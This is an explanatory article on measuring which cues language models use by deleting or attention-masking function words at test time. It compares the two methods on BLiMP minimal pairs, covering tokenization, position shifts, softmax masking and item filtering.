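# Masking or deleting words at test time to find out which cues a language model relies on

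## The question, the two interventions and the concepts behind them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. When a trained model gets something right, its answer alone does not reveal which features of the text it relied on. Test-time ablation is one way to find out: researchers take a feature, or cue, out of the input of a model whose training is over, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "that", are a cue that researchers can take away in two ways. Here is one sentence with each word's position number, first intact and then after each treatment:

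| Version | Input |
|---|---|
| Intact | brian (1) thought (2) that (3) rebecca (4) was (5) criticizing (6) him (7) |
| Function words deleted | brian (1) thought (2) rebecca (3) criticizing (4) him (5) |
| Function words masked | brian (1) thought (2) ▒ (3) rebecca (4) ▒ (5) criticizing (6) him (7) |

Deletion removes "that" and "was", and the remaining words close up and get new position numbers. Attention masking leaves both words in place but blocks the connections that pass information between them and the rest of the sentence. This differs from the masking used to train some models, in which a placeholder stands in for a hidden word. The sentence comes from *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* by Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), who applied both treatments to small models of the GPT-2 type, a design OpenAI published in 2019. They found that deletion generally lowered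 accuracy more. They kept pronouns such as "him" because deleting them would also remove the participants in the event.

### Three questions about a cue

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the cue carries useful information in the text, whether a particular trained model uses the cue, and whether a model needed it to learn grammar in the first place. An experiment that answers one of these questions can leave the other two open.

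To find out what the text offers, researchers train a fresh model on text without the cue and see how well it predicts. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, did this with words hundreds of tokens before the word to be predicted. Models that trained with only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of that distant context predicted slightly better than models that had all of it, probably because they overfitted less. Yet when a model trained on whole text and lost words only at test time, the damage was large. So the same kind of deletion can be harmless by one measure and costly by the other. (The result says little about grammar inside a sentence, since the nearby words stayed intact.)

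Test-time ablation keeps the trained model fixed and tests which cues it uses. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to an earlier kind of network. Dropping function words from the recent context raised the network's prediction loss by about 15%, which was not much different from the effect of dropping the same proportion of words at random. This suggests a problem with the method, because if random gaps do as much harm, the harm may have little to do with grammar.

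Finding a cue inside a model does not show that the model uses it either. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property in the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent each word in the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a Google language model. Their probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they erased that information from the vectors, BERT predicted words no less accurately (94.0% correct before, 94.2% after). Erasing coarse part-of-speech information, however, lowered accuracy by 32 points. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may have already used phrase boundaries at an earlier stage of its processing, so the finding applies only to the stage they tested. Interventional methods like this are still uncommon.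 In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) found them in only 19% of the 337 articles they reviewed on what these models know about syntax.

Answering the question about learning requires changing the training text. Yang and colleagues trained one set of models on ordinary English and another on English without function words. On a grammar test where guessing would give 50%, the first set scored 72.7% and the second 60.7%. The second set also took the test on sentences without function words, so part of the 12-point gap may come from information missing from those sentences rather than from how the models learned. That part would bear on the question about the text.

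Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw a similar distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They argue that the right method for dividing the credit for a prediction among the input features depends on whether one wants to describe the model or the data behind it. Whether a model relies on "that" and "was" is a question about the model.

### Tokens, attention and position numbers

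Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The GPT-2 models of Yang and colleagues had a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. Common words are usually a single token, while rarer ones are split into several. The numbering in the table above is simplified to count every word as one token.

A model of the GPT type learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Multiplying those predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

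$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and the bar means "given". The grammar tests below depend on the sentence probabilities computed from this product.

To predict well, the model has to bring information from earlier tokens to the place where it makes the prediction. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, attention does this work. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula:

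$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the vector at each position. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of these vectors, with one row per position. To update "criticizing", the model multiplies that word's query with the key of each position it can draw on, which gives one score per position. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, so that they do not grow too large. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these powers, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The new information for "criticizing" is the weighted average of the values.

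Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A programmer can block the middle position by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes exactly zero, and the other two rise to about 0.88 and 0.12. Blocking a token therefore also changes how much the model takes from every remaining token. A transformer repeats this operation in successive layers and in several parallel "heads" within each layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

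Left-to-right models already depend on minus infinity, because during training each position must not draw on the words it is supposed to predict. In GPT-2, a position can use only itself and earlier positions. BERT reads in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words from the context on either side. If "that" is removed from the example, a left-to-right model still represents "brian thought" exactly as before, because those words come first, and only the representations of later words can change. In BERT, the representation of every word in the sentence may change. Results from one kind of model therefore do not automatically apply to the other, and few studies compare them. Graichen and colleagues found that 59% of studies looked only at models that read in both directions, 28% looked only at left-to-right models, and 13% compared the two.

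The attention formula does not depend on word order, since shuffling the keys together with their values leaves the weighted average unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each token's vector a second vector that encodes its position number, built from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. They also tried learned position vectors, which GPT-2 uses, and got nearly identical results. Either way, the model receives each word's position. Deletion moves "him" from position 7 to position 5 and puts "rebecca" directly after "thought". Masking keeps the original numbers, which still carry information about the missing words. For example, a gap at position 3 indicates that something stood between "thought" and "rebecca".

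### Function words

Linguists divide vocabulary into content words, which name things, events and qualities, and function words, which mostly show how the other words fit together. Function words form small closed classes, such as prepositions, that rarely gain new members, whereas a language gains new nouns every year. The boundary between content and function words is disputed, so an experiment needs an explicit list of function words. Yang and colleagues used 116 English words: determiners, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, coordinating conjunctions (such as "and") and subordinating conjunctions (such as "because"). They left out pronouns, numerals and words of degree.

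Function words are a hard test case, most obviously because they are so frequent. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia make up 23–25% of the text. Such high-frequency tokens include many determiners and prepositions. Removing all the function words therefore changes almost every sentence, and most of them substantially, while removing a rare construction changes only a few.

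Function words are also predictable, in two senses. One concerns what a function word reveals about its surroundings. Yang and colleagues measured this in 186 languages with the conditional entropy

$$H(X \mid Y = y) = -\sum_x p(x \mid y)\log_2 p(x \mid y)$$

where $y$ is a word's part of speech and $x$ is the part of speech of a word grammatically linked to it. A low value means that the links are easy to guess, as with "the", which nearly always attaches to a noun. Function words had lower values than content words throughout.

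The other sense concerns how well the context predicts the function word itself. Gupta and colleagues traced the predictions of four models through their layers and found that function words reach the top of the ranking earlier than nouns and verbs do. Some of this head start probably arises because the early layers favour very common tokens whatever the context, so they are often right when the answer is "the". Still, predictability makes an ablation harder to interpret. A model that can infer a missing "was" from "rebecca … criticizing" may lose little when the word is removed, even if it uses the word whenever it is present, so a small drop in performance is weak evidence that a model ignores function words.

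Function words also tend to stand at the edges of phrases, as "in" and "the" do in "in the garden". Yang and colleagues found that, across languages, a median of 95% of function words stand at a phrase boundary, compared with 58% of content words. The lowest figure for function words was 55%, in Korean. These figures rest on some approximations. The treebanks the team used mark links between words, not phrases, so they reconstructed the phrases from the links. They counted only prepositions, determiners and conjunctions as function words, and only adjectives and numerals as content words. They also treated a word as standing at a boundary if its neighbour of the same class did, which is how "the" qualifies in "in the garden". They acknowledge that these adjustments reflect assumptions drawn from English. Even allowing for this, a function word often also marks where a phrase or clause begins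 or ends. In the example, "that" is a particular word and also a sign that a new clause starts. Deletion removes both the word and its position, while masking removes only the word.

### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

Measuring a drop requires a task with right and wrong answers. For grammar the usual choice is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect, one grammatical and one not:

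- brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him
- brian thought that rebecca was criticizing himself

"Himself" has to refer to the subject of its own clause, but that subject is Rebecca, usually a woman's name. "Him" can refer to Brian, usually a man's name. To get this right on grammatical grounds, a model has to treat "rebecca was criticizing" as a separate clause, which "that" and "was" both help to mark. The model passes if it gives the first sentence the higher probability.

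It would be simpler to give the model single sentences and call the probable ones grammatical, but probability also depends on what a sentence says. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, make this precise by writing the probability of a string $s$ as

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

where $m$ is the message behind the string and $g$ records whether the speaker put it into words grammatically. An unlikely message can outweigh a grammatical error. GPT-2 finds the correct "The moons emerge" less probable than the faulty "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. If both sentences convey nearly the same message, $P(m)$ hardly differs between them and the error accounts for most of the difference.

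Some critics object that people can judge a sentence without seeing its counterpart, so a model that needs the comparison does not know grammar as people do. Hu and colleagues answer that their account predicts overlap between the scores of unpaired good and bad sentences. The dispute matters less for ablation, which measures how one model's score changes on the same pairs.

The standard collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built for English. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena such as subject–verb agreement and the reference of pronouns. A script generates the sentences by filling linguists' templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Guessing scores 50%. Individual people agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote of twenty raters agreed with them 96.4% of the time.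 GPT-2 reached 81.5% in 2019. The best model in the review by Graichen and colleagues equals or beats people in 7 of the 11 categories the review compares.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's template-generated sentences for varying little in structure and often being implausible. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the comparison stays fair. That argument is a good defence of the test with intact sentences, but a weaker one for ablation, because a sentence may already be unlike ordinary prose before anyone removes a word.

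Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it is tested on. Deleting words can produce strings like "brian thought rebecca criticizing him", which are rare in ordinary English, and masking cuts individual words out of attention, which never happens in normal training. A drop in performance may therefore reflect the loss of the cue, the strangeness of the input, or both.

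## Deleting words from the input

Deletion changes only the text, so researchers can use it on any model that outputs probabilities without changing the model's code. They choose a list of words to delete, label the part of speech of every word in the test sentences, remove the listed words, tokenize the remaining text, and discard any test items that deletion has made invalid. Choices at each step affect how much accuracy falls.

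### Choosing the words

The list comes first, because researchers who adjusted it after seeing the results could tune the drop. Yang and colleagues built theirs from Universal Dependencies, a scheme for labelling grammar in the same way across languages. They took five of its closed classes and collected the English words that carried one of those labels in two hand-annotated collections of text. After they discarded obvious annotation errors and forms with fewer than ten occurrences, 116 words remained:

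| Class | Forms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 54 | of, in, by, than |
| Auxiliary verbs | 30 | was, have, could, 's |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 18 | that, because, whether |
| Determiners | 16 | the, this, no, every |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 4 | and, but, or, yet |

The counts add up to 122 because six forms ("that", "as", "after", "before", "until" and "till") belong to two classes.

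Yang and colleagues kept pronouns in the input so that a model would not fail merely because a verb had lost its subject or object. They also kept numerals and degree quantifiers (words such as "many") because these behave partly like content words. Many have degrees, they can serve as predicates by themselves, and in many languages they behave like adjectives.

These exclusions limit the damage to meaning but do not prevent it. "Not" stays in the sentence because it is a particle, which is not one of the five deleted classes. But "no" is deleted as a determiner, so "no guests" becomes "guests".

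### Removing them and tokenizing again

The same spelling can be a function word in one sentence and a content word in another, so a list of spellings is not enough to decide which words to delete. The 116 words include "art", presumably because of phrases like "thou art". One of the BLiMP sentences generated by Warstadt and colleagues mentions an "art gallery", and deleting every listed spelling would reduce that phrase to "gallery". Yang and colleagues therefore used Stanza, a program that labels each word's part of speech from its context. It has to run on the intact sentence, because deletion removes much of that context.

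Part-of-speech taggers make mistakes, but not all of them affect which words are deleted. In one of Yang and colleagues' altered versions of English, every determiner became "the" and every auxiliary became "will". Their example sentence became "brian thought the rebecca will criticizing him", so the tagger seems to have mistaken the conjunction "that" for a determiner. Deletion would remove "that" under either tag.

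Tagging errors do more harm when they confuse a listed class with an unlisted one. In BLiMP's "Joel discovered the vase that Patricia might take", Universal Dependencies treats "that" as a relative pronoun, which should be kept. If the tagger labels it a conjunction, it is deleted, and the sentence becomes one word shorter than its ungrammatical partner, "Joel discovered what Patricia might take the vase". Warstadt and colleagues matched the sentences in each pair for length because length affects probability whether or not a sentence is grammatical. Shorter sentences tend to be more probable, so this mistake would favour the grammatical sentence.

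Deleting a listed word can leave part of a contraction behind. The treebanks split "can't" into "ca" and "n't", and only "ca" is on the list, so "katherine can't help herself" would become "katherine n't help herself".

The remaining words then go back through the model's own tokenizer, since token numbers differ between vocabularies. Most words keep their old tokens, but the first word may not. GPT-2's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token, so a word gets a different number at the very start of a text than it does later on. The *GPT-2* page in Hugging Face's documentation gives the example of "Hello", which is token 15496 at the start of a text and 18435 after a space. Deleting "the" from "the castle stood empty" moves "castle" to the start, so the model receives a different vector for it. Adding a space in front restores the usual token, but Hugging Face warns that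 this may lower performance, because GPT-2 was not trained that way. Capital letters can cause a similar problem when a sentence loses its first word. Yang and colleagues avoided it by putting their text in lower case.

### New positions and new neighbours

Each remaining word moves forward by the number of deleted words that stood before it:

| Word | Position before | Position after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
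| brian | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| thought | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| that | 3 | deleted | |
| rebecca | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| was | 5 | deleted | |
| criticizing | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| him | 7 | 5 | −2 |

After the deletion, the model adds the vector for position 4 to "criticizing" instead of "rebecca". (GPT-2 counts from 0, which does not affect the shifts.) The distance from "brian" to "him" falls from six places to four, while "criticizing" and "him" stay next to each other. Deletion thus changes which words get which position numbers and how far apart related words are. The new numbers are not unusual, because deletion can only lower them and low position numbers occur in every training text.

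In longer texts the shifts can be large. Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, analysed stories and descriptions typed by 1,100 volunteers. About half the words were stop words, a loose term for very common words that text-processing programs often discard. The median retelling of Cinderella had 212 words, so removing the stop words from a story of that length would move its last word about a hundred places closer to the start.

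Deletion also puts words next to each other that were apart before. Deleting "that" leaves "thought rebecca", which is ordinary English because people often omit "that". But deleting "was" leaves "rebecca criticizing him", which is less usual after "thought" because the clause normally needs "was".

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, measured how removing a word can change the attention weights inside a model. They used BERT-type text classifiers, and their example contained the words "metric is amazing". The attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07 in the intact text. It rose to 0.12 when they removed "is", but only to 0.08 when they replaced "is" with [UNK], a placeholder for words outside the vocabulary. Their explanation is that removal makes "metric" and "amazing" neighbours, whereas the placeholder keeps every word in its position.

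Part of the rise may be arithmetic, since the share of attention that "is" received has to go to the other words. With all other scores unchanged, this would explain the whole rise only if "is" had received about 42% of the attention from "metric", since 0.07 divided by 0.58 is 0.12. The placeholder takes up a share of its own, so the comparison does not separate the effects of new neighbours and the freed share. It is also a single example, and it concerns attention, not accuracy. Still, the weight rose by about 70% after one word was deleted, and deleting all function words often removes several from a sentence.

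### Sentences that become the same

Nour and colleagues decided against removing stop words, partly because of what it does to sentences like these:

- Cinderella looked for a slipper hidden in the castle
- Cinderella looked at a slipper hidden by the castle

In the first, Cinderella is searching for the slipper, which is somewhere inside the castle. In the second, she can already see it, and the castle either is next to it or hid it. After deletion, both read "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle". Yang and colleagues' list also includes all the deleted words, so their procedure would give the same result. Nour and colleagues call the example extreme, and most sentences probably have enough content words to stay distinct, but they can still lose much of their meaning.

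Suppose a test asks whether Cinderella can see the slipper, and the right answer is no for the first sentence and yes for the second. Deletion makes the sentences identical, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same input will get exactly one right, an accuracy of 50%. A model that answered both correctly before the deletion must have been using the deleted words, because the sentences differ in nothing else. The results on the intact sentences already show this, so the fall to 50% adds no information about the model.

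### Discarding test items

Grammar tests have a related problem when deletion removes the word that separates the good sentence from the bad one. BLiMP contrasts "That adult has brought that purple octopus" with "That adult has brought those purple octopus". After deletion, both become "adult brought purple octopus". The model gives identical sentences the same probability, so every such pair would count as a failure.

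Deleting a word sometimes reverses which sentence in a pair is grammatical. "Craig explored that grocery store" is grammatical and "Craig explored that grocery stores" is not. Without "that", the plural version is grammatical, while "Craig explored grocery store" lacks a determiner. A model with perfect grammar would now prefer the sentence that the test marks as wrong, so its accuracy would fall even though it judged the pair correctly both before and after the deletion.

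Yang and colleagues used three filters to deal with this:

1. They removed every set of pairs in which the critical word is a function word. This took out 13 of BLiMP's 67 sets: eight on agreement between determiners and nouns, four on quantifiers, and one on words like "ever" in questions. The last kind contrasts sentences such as "should anna ever sing" and "anna should ever sing", which both lose "should" and end up with the same words in the same order.
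2. They removed individual pairs that had become identical. "Suzy doesn't lie" and "Suzy don't lie", for instance, would both become "suzy n't lie".
3. They were comparing models trained on several altered versions of English, so if a pair had to go in one version, they removed it for all of them. Every model then faced the same underlying items.

A similar rule applies to tests of a single model, where the intact and ablated scores have to come from the same pairs. In tests by Warstadt and colleagues, GPT-2 scored 93.3% on the eight sets for agreement between determiners and nouns, against 81.5% overall. Leaving out those sets lowers the overall score to about 79.9% before anyone deletes a word. A researcher who left them out of only the ablated test would therefore overstate the drop caused by deleting words by about 1.6 points.

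The filters miss pairs where deleting words changes the right answer but leaves the two sentences different. In BLiMP's "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", the incorrect version ends in "herself". Removing "a", "of" and "about" gives "lot actresses that thought alice healed themselves". "Alice" now looks like the subject of "healed", which makes "herself" at least as good an ending as "themselves". The pair still passes all three filters because the critical word is a pronoun and the two versions differ.

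Human judgments could identify such cases. BLiMP's twenty raters judged five pairs from each set, and a set qualified only if the majority agreed with the intended answer on at least four of the five, which two sets failed to do. Collecting the same judgments on the shortened sentences would show which answers still hold, although some shortened pairs may be too garbled for people to have a clear preference.

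### What a drop after deletion shows

Deleting words also gives the remaining words new positions and neighbours, and in some sentences it introduces new tokens or changes the meaning. If a model loses ten points on properly filtered items, the drop alone shows that the model is sensitive to the deletion and these changes together, but not how much each one contributed. The same is true of the drops that Yang and colleagues found when they deleted function words from the test sentences of their GPT-2 models.

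Some of the changes may even improve a model's score. Warstadt and colleagues report evidence that models do worse on agreement when the words that must agree are further apart, and deletion brings such words closer together. A model that relied on the function words might lose fifteen points without them and gain five from the shorter distances, for a net drop of ten. A model that made no use of function words might also drop ten points, because the remaining words have unfamiliar neighbours.

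## Blocking attention to and from words

Attention masking changes the attention calculation and leaves the text intact, so every word keeps its tokens and position number. Masking "the" at the start of a sentence, for example, does not make "castle" the sentence-initial token, as deleting "the" would. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researcher must also match words to tokens. A function word that the tokenizer splits into three pieces needs three masked positions. If the tokenizer and the part-of-speech tagger split a contraction at different places, no set of tokens matches the auxiliary exactly.

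### Minus infinity before the softmax

The mask changes some of the attention scores before the softmax turns them into weights. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), a mathematical analysis of how sharply the output of attention can change with its input, describes a mask as a list of pairs of positions whose scores become minus infinity. Written as a sum, the rule is

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + b_{ij}$$

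Here $s_{ij}$ is the score between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, and $s'_{ij}$ is the score after masking. The added term $b_{ij}$ is minus infinity for a pair on the list and 0 for every other pair. Many programs use a large negative number instead of minus infinity.

Suppose the model is updating "criticizing", and the attention weights are 0.5 for "was", 0.3 for "rebecca", 0.2 for "criticizing" itself, and almost zero for the earlier words. Blocking "was" makes its weight zero and removes its term from the softmax denominator, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. The other two weights are then divided by their sum, becoming 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

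Some other treatments look similar but give different weights:

| Treatment of "was" | was | rebecca | criticizing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Score set to minus infinity | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Key and value set to zero | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |

Zeroing the weight after the softmax leaves the other weights adding up to only 0.5. The resulting vector points in the same direction as with minus infinity but is half as long, so "criticizing" receives half as much from "rebecca". A drop in accuracy could then come from this weakening rather than from the loss of "was". Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, tested this variant separately on image classifiers because programmers often implement dropout (randomly switching off connections during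 training) in the same way.

Replacing the word's key and value with zeros is worse. A key of zeros has a score of 0 with every query, and $e^0$ is 1, so the word still gets a share of the attention. The 0.17 in the table assumes original scores of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. If all three had been lower by 3, the intact weights would have been the same, but the zeroed word would get 80% of the attention while adding nothing to the output. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Dynamic Vision Transformers with Dynamic Token Sparsification* when they tried to discard parts of an image by setting their vectors to zero, and switched to masking.

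Published descriptions do not always make clear which method a study used. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes masking as setting the attention weights of removed tokens to 0. This could mean either setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax or zeroing their weights after it. Checking whether the remaining weights add up to one would distinguish the two.

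A word mask removes certain words from all attention heads, whereas Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, switched off one head at a time for all words. They recorded the intact model's attention weights and reused them in the ablated run, so that only the content passing between words changed. (The simpler method gave them similar results.) Word masking doesn't hold the weights fixed in this way. The weights among the remaining words grow to fill the blocked word's share, and in later layers they also shift because the vectors used to compute them have changed.

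### Attention to a word and attention from it

A mask can block attention to a word or from it. In the table below, each row is a position the model is updating, and each column is a position it might draw on. Blocking attention to "that" removes the connection marked "to", and blocking attention from "that" removes the connections marked "from". A left-to-right model never draws on the words marked "later".

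| Updating | brian | thought | that | rebecca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brian | open | later | later | later |
| thought | open | open | later | later |
| that | from | from | open | later |
| rebecca | open | open | to | open |

Aoyama and Wilcox point out that only one connection joins any two words in a left-to-right model, while two join them in a model like BERT. So in GPT-2, blocking attention to "that" affects only later words, and blocking attention from "that" cuts only its links to earlier words.

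Blocking attention to "that" prevents later words from using the identity of that word or any information it has gathered from "brian thought". Later words can still attend directly to "brian" and "thought", and so can "that".

Blocking attention from "that" to earlier words leaves its identity and position available to later words, but "that" can no longer pass on information from the words before it. If the model normally combines "thought" and "that" into a signal that a reported thought begins here, the later words have to get the information from "thought" directly.

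Yang and colleagues blocked attention both to and from function words, which they describe as turning the words into content-free placeholders. If every layer blocks attention to a word, also blocking attention from it doesn't affect the other words, because they receive no information from its position. The second block affects only predictions made from the masked position.

Some studies block attention only between particular groups of tokens. *VLA-Trace* (2026) studies models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It blocks attention from the positions that produce movements to the words of the instruction and leaves all other connections open. This tests only the instruction's direct influence on the movements, since the instruction may still affect them through the image tokens, if those attend to it. Removing a word's influence altogether requires blocking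 attention to it from every other token.

### What a padding mask blocks

Common software for language models already has a mask for marking padding. Programs that process several texts at once add meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The mask is a list with a one for each real token and a zero for each padding token. Setting a function word's entry to zero makes the program treat the word as padding. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed words from the input of text classifiers this way.

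Such a mask normally blocks attention to the chosen tokens but not from them. The version that Covert and colleagues wrote for image models shows why:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T} - (1 - S)\cdot\infty}{\sqrt{h'}}\right)$$

Here $h'$ is the length of a key, and $S$ is a matrix that repeats the same list of ones and zeros in every row. Every position, masked or not, is therefore blocked from attending to the masked words. A masked word can still attend to the kept words, but not to itself or to other masked words.

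If the program assigns position numbers by counting only unmasked tokens, which makes sense when a text starts with padding, the remaining words get new numbers. The researcher would then measure the effect of deleting words while believing it to be the effect of masking them.

### Words with nothing left to attend to

If a researcher blocks all attention to and from the word "that", including its attention to itself, every score in its row is minus infinity and the softmax divides zero by zero. The same thing happens when the formula in *Infor-Coef* (2023), a method that speeds up language models by discarding tokens, is applied to a discarded token. The formula keeps a connection only when it keeps both tokens, so every term in the discarded token's row is zero, and so is their sum in the denominator.

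A program usually records the result as "not a number". In the next layer, the model multiplies the value at "that" by a weight of zero when it computes the vectors of the kept words, but zero times "not a number" is still "not a number". One masked word can therefore ruin the vectors of all the words after it.

A large negative number avoids the crash but may hide the mistake. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so in exact arithmetic the mask would have no effect on that row. In practice, a 32-bit floating-point number near one billion can record only differences of about 64, so subtracting a billion rounds all the scores to the same value, and the word that was meant to be isolated attends equally to the words it should ignore.

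The usual solution is to let every token attend to itself. Rao and colleagues did this for numerical stability and showed that it does not affect the other tokens. The masked token gives itself a weight of 1 and keeps its own content, but passes none of it to other tokens. In a related experiment, *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) instead blocks attention to everything except the current token and the first one. It keeps the first token available because models often direct spare attention there and work more normally when they can.

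A mask that blocks only attention to function words can fail in the same way. Suppose a left-to-right model reads a sentence that starts with "in the garden", with no marker before it. The word "in" can attend only to itself, and "the" can attend only to "in" and itself, so a mask that covers both words leaves them nothing to attend to. A padding mask blocks attention in this way, so a researcher who uses one to remove function words has to check how the program handles sentences that begin with them.

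### Masking only some layers

Every layer of the model passes information between words, so a mask that covers only some layers leaves other routes open. Suppose a researcher masks "that" in layers 7 to 12 of a 12-layer model. In the first six layers, the vector for "rebecca" still takes in information from "that", and "criticizing" can get the same information from "rebecca" in the later layers. Masking only layers 1 to 6 leaves a different route open. Each layer adds to a word's vector without replacing it, so the vector for "that" can still identify the word in layer 7, where later words can draw on it.

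*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) acknowledges this leakage in its own experiments, which trace how a model retrieves facts. It blocks a range of layers instead of one, which reduces the leakage but doesn't rule it out. It also argues that if blocking a connection does damage despite the leakage, that connection must matter. This is right, but when a partial mask does no damage, the model may still have used the word in the layers the mask left open.

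An experiment on language switching shows how misleading such a result can be. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines tokens that make a 32-layer model change language. Knocking out those tokens in the late layers alone had no effect, although the model plainly depended on them. By then attention had already carried their information to other positions. When the knockout began at the first layer, the trigger stopped working, however many further layers it covered. (The knockout set the stored keys and values to zero, so the tokens may still have taken up some attention, but they passed nothing on.)

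Masking only the early layers is not always enough to change a model's output. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) masked the most influential patches of an image in the first few layers of an image classifier. Masking fewer than six layers did not affect the classifications, even when the mask covered many patches, while masking more than six made performance fall steeply. The study used six, half of the layers, because this gave a visible but moderate effect. That is reasonable for comparing which patches matter most, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the number of layers masked.

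Partial masks are more useful for finding where in the model a token has its effect. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) compresses a text into a single vector that the model then reads. It masks that vector in one layer at a time, then in all layers up to a chosen one, and then in all layers from a chosen one to the last. A test of whether a model relies on function words at all should mask them in every layer.

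### Why masking matches deletion with the old numbers

When the mask covers every layer, the remaining words get exactly the same internal vectors as they would if the researcher deleted the function words and let every other word keep its original position number. To see why, we can compare a masked run on the whole sentence with a shortened run on only "brian thought rebecca criticizing him", with the position numbers 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7.

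1. **Before the first layer**, GPT-2 adds each word's token vector to the vector for its position number. Each kept word has the same token and the same number in both runs, so it starts with the same vector.

2. **In the attention step**, suppose that the kept words still have the same vectors in both runs. Then their queries, keys and values are also the same, and so are the scores between them. In the masked run, the new information for position $i$ is

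$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} m_j\, e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} m_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score, $v_j$ is the value at position $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for a kept word and 0 for a blocked one. The blocked words drop out of both sums. What remains is exactly the calculation in the shortened run.

3. **In the rest of the layer**, the model works on each position separately. It adds the new information to the existing vector, rescales the result, and passes it through a small network, the feed-forward layer, which takes no input from other positions. Equal vectors going in therefore give equal vectors coming out.

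The kept words therefore have the same vectors after the first layer in both runs. The same argument applies to every later layer, so any prediction the model makes from a kept word is also the same in both runs. For a model like BERT, the sums run over all positions instead of only the earlier ones, but the argument is otherwise the same.

Covert and colleagues state this result for image models, and engineers rely on it to make models faster. *LearnPruner* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, masks unneeded image tokens during training and discards them when the model is in use. Rao and colleagues do the same with image classifiers, discarding 66% of the tokens in stages and losing no more than half a percentage point of accuracy. In a 12-layer model, they discard tokens before layers 4, 7 and 10. Masking a token from layer 4 on is equivalent to discarding it there,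 but not to leaving it out from the start, because the first three layers use all the tokens.

The relation holds only under certain conditions:

- Every layer and every head must block attention to the chosen words from all the kept words. *MSViT* (2023), another method for image models, makes the same point about layers: the mask has to apply in every attention block, while the feed-forward layers need no change.
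- The blocking has to happen before the softmax, so that the remaining weights add up to one.
- No other part of the model may mix positions. Some image classifiers average the final vectors of all patches, and Covert and colleagues note that the average then has to leave out the masked ones.
- The kept words must have the same tokens and position numbers in both runs.
- The prediction must come from a kept position.

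Some newer models build the distance between two positions into the attention score instead of adding a position vector at the start. The argument still works for these models, as long as the distances come from the original position numbers.

A researcher can also use this relation to check the code by deleting the function words, keeping the remaining tokens' original position numbers, and comparing the predictions with those of the masked run. If they differ by more than a tiny rounding error, the mask is letting some attention through or one of the other conditions does not hold.

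### The gaps that masking leaves

Ordinary deletion changes only the starting point of this argument, because the remaining words get new position numbers:

| Treatment | brian | thought | rebecca | criticizing | him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Deletion, old numbers kept | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Ordinary deletion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

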